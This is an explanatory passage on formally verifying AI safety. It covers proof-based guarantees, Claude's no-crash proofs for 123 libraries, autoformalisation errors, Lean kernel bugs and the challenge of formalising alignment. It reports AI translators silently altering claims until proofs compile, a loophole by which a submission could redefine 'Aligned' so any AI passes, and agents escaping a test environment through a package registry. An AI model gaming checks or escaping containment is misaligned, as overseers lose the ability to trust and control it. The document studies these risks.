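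The framework avoids the problem of describing preferences in terms of weights and text because its specification is about the world. But it needs a good model of the world. Critics such as Andrew Dickson have argued that proofs apply only to symbolic models, and that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world accurate enough to support strong guarantees against the harms people worry about most.

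Suppose a proof limits the chance of a catastrophe to one in a million if its formal model is right, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model leaves out something important. The proof gives no protection in that case, so the overall limit is about one in a thousand. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change this limit. For example, the seL4 proofs leave out timing, through which secrets can leak, and a microkernel is far easier to model than a city or a human body.

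Defenders reply that a model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of being exact, so that the guarantee holds if the truth lies anywhere within the range. They add that an explicit model at least gives experts something to criticise. This is a good answer for narrow systems, where the range can be small. For a general assistant, a range wide enough to include the truth would probably also include disasters after almost any action, so the verifier would approve almost nothing.

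Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme under Dalrymple in 2024 to develop the approach. Nobody seems to have published a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI acting in the world. The most visible progress has been in software, where a mathematical model of the relevant world already exists. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several start-ups are building AI systems to verify code in Lean. One of them is &Truth, whose co-founder Clark Barrett also co-wrote the 2024 framework.

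### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes the largest result so far. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs.

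Fuzzing already has a clear standard, which is that the program should not crash on any input. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and proved that the programs meet them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points. For each one, they show that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, which is too many to test.

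The halting problem was not an obstacle because Claude had to deal with only these programs. If a proof failed because of a bug, Claude could fix the bug and prove the new version correct. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report by RBC-Ukraine, one of the bugs in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, according to the same report. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) had expected this division of labour to make verification much cheaper.

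The guarantees have limits similar to those of seL4's proofs. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on a modelled RISC-V processor with a modelled version of Linux. Anthropic emphasises that they cover only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. A proof that a library never crashes, for example, does not show that it returns correct answers.

Another Anthropic experiment suggests that finding bugs depends heavily on having the specification. Help Net Security reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old code containing 21 known logic bugs, which break rules that the software should follow but that often nobody has written down. They asked it to find the bugs by writing informal correctness proofs, which no proof assistant checked. It found 8 when it had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied them. When the model reviewed the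 code directly instead, supplying the rules raised the count from 11 to 20. Newer models had seen many of the older bugs in training, which may have raised the scores, but memory is unlikely to explain the difference because the bugs were the same with and without the rules.

Nobody can state alignment as a rule as clear as "does not crash", but parts of the system around an AI do have such rules. A developer could use the same methods to prove that no program written by an AI runs until a gatekeeper approves it. The proof would cover the code that enforces the approval, so it would still hold if the gatekeeper approved everything.

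## Studies of whether formal statements say what was meant

When Claude proved properties of 123 software libraries, the specifications came from existing fuzz tests. Most formal statements are instead translated from ordinary language. Researchers have recently started to measure how often the translation is wrong. Nearly all of the measurements come from mathematics, where a textbook or paper gives the intended meaning.

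### Statements that compile but mean something else

Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements for a good translation: Lean accepts the code, the proof has no gaps, the formal theorem states the same thing as the original, and the formal proof follows the original argument. Lean can check the first two, but the other two need a judge.

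*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of translating 3/2 = 1.5 into Lean. If the translator doesn't specify the type of number, Lean treats 3 and 2 as whole numbers and rounds the division down. The theorem becomes 3/2 = 1, which has a valid proof but is not what was meant.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, tested AI systems on 178 theorems at postgraduate and research level. The systems received each theorem and its proof in ordinary mathematical language and had to write both in Lean. To judge the translations, Han and colleagues split each intended theorem into simpler ones, which they call shadows. For example, the earlier theorem about an AI behind a filter would have two shadows, one concluding that the AI's choice has no chance of catastrophe and the other that the human doesn't strictly prefer any other safe option on the menu. A translation passes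 if it implies both shadows and the shadows together imply it. A translation that left out the human would not imply the second shadow, and one that added an extra conclusion would not follow from the two shadows.

The best system was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8 with extra tools for searching Lean's library and compiling drafts. Its output compiled for 61.8 percent of the problems, but both compiled and had the right meaning for only 11.2 percent. Of the 110 outputs that compiled, 20 passed, 20 claimed too little, 5 claimed too much, and 65 failed in both directions. The extra tools raised the share that compiled by 41.6 percentage points, but the share with the right meaning by only 8.4.

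The low score could have come from an overly strict test, so two mathematicians independently judged the compiled outputs of six other setups and found only 17.8 percent faithful. The shadow test matched their judgments 98.8 percent of the time and never passed a statement they had rejected. Language models were much worse judges. Three models cast nine votes on each statement, and the majority vote accepted only 9.3 percent of the faithful ones.

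Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, and results depend heavily on the task. On ProofNet, a benchmark of shorter undergraduate theorems, the share of outputs that compiled was on average only 2.1 percentage points higher than the share with the right meaning. On a research-level benchmark that Jana and colleagues built, Claude Code's outputs were semantically correct 41.9 percent of the time alone and 79.8 percent with their system added. A definition of an aligned AI is more like the problems in ShadowBench than those in ProofNet, because it usually has several clauses and relies on other definitions written for the purpose.

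Translators can also correct mistakes without flagging them. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests this with 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning and altered versions of them. If an alteration makes a step false and Lean can still prove the translation, the translator must have changed the claim. All four specialised translators often did this, and general-purpose models did it much less often.

*LeanSide* (2026) describes a similar effect in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes didn't match. The Lean version could not compile with the mistake in it, so the system kept revising it until the mistake was gone.

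A system that translates human preferences into formal statements could also change their meaning. Someone who makes Allais's choices violates expected utility theory, and a system that revises its code until a theorem about expected utility compiles could easily replace that person's preferences with ones that fit the theory.

### Errors that survive review

Published statements contain many errors too. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checkers on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 had mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample, a vacuous theorem or an unsound axiom. These faults can make AI provers look better or worse than they are. When Han and colleagues used ProofNet, they left out 31 percent of its problems because the reference statements were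 known to be faulty. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that some formal statements in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, included the solution when the informal problem did not.

Expert review reduces errors in formal statements but doesn't eliminate them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open problems. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but in an audit of 100 statements, 14 were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than they should have been.

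In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 formal statements by hand over ten months, each the main result of a paper in that leading journal. They reviewed every statement in depth, but audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50.

In seven other cases, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. For example, one paper bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of the logarithm of a number ℓ. This is impossible if ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then 0. Any expert would know to exclude that case, but a formal statement has to exclude it explicitly.

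Provers have made such errors more visible because they prove what is written. AlphaProof, an AI prover from Google DeepMind, regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and its successes mostly reveal statements that are wrong. Several of the best-known cases are problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which a website collects:

- **Problem 978** is about the values f(n) of a polynomial of degree k. It asked whether infinitely many of them are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. If k is 3, this means that no prime divides f(n) at all, so f(n) must be 1 or −1, which happens for only finitely many n. Attempts to formalise the problem led to a corrected version that excludes this case and several others.
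- **Problem 124** had an extra assumption in its formal statement that nobody intended. Boris Alexeev used the statement with Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, and got a proof. A proof that used the assumption would have solved an easier problem, but Aristotle's did not use it.
- **Problem 728** was vaguely worded on the website. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had built from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says that Erdős's intended reading was unclear at the time, but describes the problem as now fully resolved.

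Lean could certify the proofs of Problems 124 and 728, but only people could decide whether those proofs answered Erdős's questions. Writing the formal statement before anyone has a proof helps, because nobody can then adjust the statement to fit the proof. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra appeared in 2026, the Formal Conjectures collection already contained a statement of the conjecture, and a formal disproof of that statement confirmed the counterexample.

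The error rates are uncertain because the judges make mistakes. *SemantEq* (2026) tests an automated judge on 1,303 pairs of formal statements that people had already labelled. Reviewers rechecked the pairs labelled "equivalent" and changed 102 to "not equivalent". Some of these changes may reflect a different standard, since the original labels recorded faithfulness to the informal text and the new ones recorded equivalence to a reference statement. *Fyan* (2026) compares two automated judges on 300 pairs. Under the original expert labels, only the simpler judge was right on 45 pairs, and only the other was right on 22. After the labels were rechecked, those figures were 24 and 43, which reversed the ranking.

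### Tools that narrow what a person must read

Lean Atlas draws the definitions and theorems in a project as a network. One part of it, Lean Compass, picks out those that can change the meaning of a chosen theorem. It keeps the definitions mentioned in the theorem's statement, everything they are built from, and all axioms. A reader can skip lemmas used only in the proof, because the kernel has checked the proof and those lemmas cannot affect what the theorem says. For a theorem about `RespectsSafe`, the definition of agreeing with the human over safe options, Compass would keep `Safe` and `Lottery` and drop the lemmas used only in the proof.

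Yanahama and Sannai tested Compass on six projects. One theorem about Brownian motion, a model of random movement, depended on 227 items, of which Compass kept 14. On average, it removed 94 to 99 percent of the items in the three projects that were mostly proofs, but only 27 percent in their own cryptography project, which was mostly definitions. Alignment projects would probably resemble the cryptography project. Compass also relies on Mathlib's definitions being right, and it counts items instead of reading time, so the 14 that remain may be the hardest to understand.

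*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, which checks which results in a paper its Lean code has actually proved. LeanTrail assigns each theorem, lemma and definition one of five states, from "formalized" to "missing". A language model judges whether a Lean statement matches the one in the paper. A separate program without AI checks whether the proof depends on a `sorry`, so a mistake by the model cannot cause an unproved result to be marked as proved.

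One mismatch in the tests came from a project about sets of numbers with no three evenly spaced members. In the paper, one constant must work for every set, but the Lean statement let the constant depend on the set. A safety theorem with this flaw might guarantee only that each action has some limit on its chance of ruin, which is true even if the limit for some actions is 100 percent.

LeanTrail assigned the correct state to about 92 percent of 98 items from three projects, whether it used Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-6 Sol. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to overrate items, and 18 percent of those it reported as formalized were not. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake but recognised only about half of the formalized items. Only seven items were formalized, so these figures are rough. LeanTrail also counts a proof as complete even if it depends on a project axiom.

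*SafeVerify* checks proofs that someone, perhaps an AI, has written for another person's statement. It compares the submitted file with a target file, in which `sorry` marks the missing parts. It rechecks every declaration with the kernel, then confirms that the theorem statements and finished definitions are unchanged and that the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. A submission that proved an easier theorem under the same name would fail. The official leaderboard of PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, has used SafeVerify for some submissions, but nobody seems to have published an error rate for it.

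Its documentation describes one exception that matters for alignment. A submission may change any definition in the target file that depends on a `sorry`. If the target leaves the human's preferences H blank and defines `Aligned` in terms of H, the submission could fill in the AI's own ranking as H, or redefine `Aligned` so that every AI satisfies it. The documentation suggests making the unfinished part an input to the definition, as `RespectsSafe` does with H.

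### Bugs in the checker

All these tools rely on the kernel, and the bug Ramana Kumar found was one of several in 2026. Lean's release notes for 22 July describe another, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hulin's bug also let a malicious program prove any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible. It did not affect comparator, the tool the maintainers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. Kumar's bug was more serious because it worked even against comparator.

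Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes how Kumar's bug was discovered. On 25 July, Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Kang and Kim's *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that a later release fixed three more problems that OpenAI had found through adversarial testing with AI. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two different proofs of "False".

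Independent checkers help, but they can share a bug. Lean's release notes describe one false proof that nanoda also accepted, although the maintainers believe Lean4Lean would have rejected it.

A kernel bug differs from a wrong definition in several ways:

- A proof of "False" is unmistakable evidence of a kernel bug. A wrong definition may never lead to a contradiction.
- Developers can fix the kernel once and recheck every existing proof. Somebody has to correct each wrong definition separately, and must know what its author meant.
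- A second checker may reject a proof that exploits a kernel bug. Every correct checker accepts a valid proof about a wrong definition.
- Known exploits of the kernel took deliberate effort. People write wrong definitions by accident all the time.

For most readers of a theorem about alignment, the definitions therefore deserve far more attention than the kernel.

### Five checks, in order

No single check covers every kind of error. It makes sense to start with the cheapest.

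| Check | What it catches | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the axioms. | Unfinished proofs, and conclusions that someone assumed as axioms | Conclusions assumed as hypotheses, and wrong definitions |
| 2. Prove that a good example satisfies the definition. | Definitions that contradict themselves or demand the wrong thing | Definitions that accept everything |
| 3. Prove that plainly bad examples fail. | Vacuous or weak definitions | Errors that don't affect any of the chosen examples |
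| 4. Prove equivalence to a second formalisation, written separately. | Slips that only one author made | Misunderstandings that both authors share |
| 5. Have domain experts read the definitions. | Wrong concepts and missing conditions | Slips that are easy to read past |

The list of axioms is most useful when extra assumptions have clear names, because a user can then see exactly what to take on trust. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) names its assumptions this way for software that surrounds a language model. Of its 46 verified declarations, 17 use no axioms, and the others use the standard axioms and a set of named assumptions, sorted by type. Five of these assumptions stand for judgements by a model or a person that no proof can supply, such as whether two pieces of text have the same meaning (`ParaphraseOracle`).

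The good example used to test a definition should be one the author cares about. Testing an exact copy of the human would have shown that Li's deference clause was reversed. A totally indifferent AI is a weaker test because it satisfies many bad definitions.

About 36 percent of the statements in Formal Conjectures are small tests of this kind or basic facts about new definitions, and nearly all of these have proofs. For alignment, the bad examples should include the indifferent AI and one that seeks ruin, such as the AI that `RespectsSafe` accepts even though it values ruin at 10.

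A second formalisation of the same requirement can reveal errors that examples miss. If one version limits the probability of each catastrophe and the other applies the same limit to their total probability, tests with a single catastrophe would not distinguish them, but an attempt to prove them equivalent would fail.

Checking whether two formal statements are provably equivalent works better for definitions than for theorems. Any two true theorems are logically equivalent, because each can be proved without using the other, so a useful test has to restrict how equivalence may be proved. Failure to prove equivalence is also weak evidence that two statements differ. Han and colleagues found that one standard equivalence checker recognised only 18.6 percent of the faithful statements.

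Experts should read the definitions last, after mechanical checks have removed the errors that would waste their time. Browning and colleagues missed 11 faulty statements, so reading alone is not reliable. An AI audit can help, particularly if the AI has to look for counterexamples and test special cases, as in their audit.

### No agreed statement to compare with

Mathematicians can usually settle a dispute about a formal statement by checking it against a source. Han and colleagues had a reference version of each theorem, and LeanTrail compares code with a paper. When a theorem was unclear, Browning and colleagues asked the people who had proved it. Nobody can do this for "the AI respects human preferences", because there is no authoritative source for what it means.

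A reader can still check a formal definition against its author's own explanation, and this check shows that Li's deference clause is backwards. But the check would not reveal whether the explanation is itself a bad account of alignment. Nobody could calculate an error rate for alignment definitions like the ones for mathematics, because there are no known correct definitions to compare them with.

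Mathematical sources can be faulty too, but the fault is usually easy to recognise. Once someone noticed that Problem 978 had a trivial answer when k was 3, it was clear that Erdős had not meant to include that case. A few alignment cases are as clear, such as an AI that picks ruin over tea, and the third check covers those. Most cases are harder. Should an AI accept a 0.1 percent chance of ruin to get a cure, on behalf of a person who would accept it? A copy of the human would accept the risk, and an AI with lexicographic preferences would refuse it. A mathematician who found two formalisations that disagreed like this would check which one matched the source, but here people have to decide which one they want.

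The fourth check is also weaker for alignment, because two authors who both represent people by expected utility could prove their definitions equivalent and both be wrong about anyone who makes Allais's choices. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) report a similar limit in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, on AI systems that improve themselves. Lean helped them refute their conjecture that picking the best answer from several AI agents could beat the best single agent. But they note that Lean could not check their modelling assumptions, which matter most.

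Even an agreed definition would have to match the deployed system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment through its package registry, a service for downloading software, and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Kang and Kim, the tests of the environment had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but agents could also make it send requests to other servers. They point out that a safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. For a theorem about alignment to apply, A must match a trained network and H must match a person, and networks and people are both harder to describe than a package registry.
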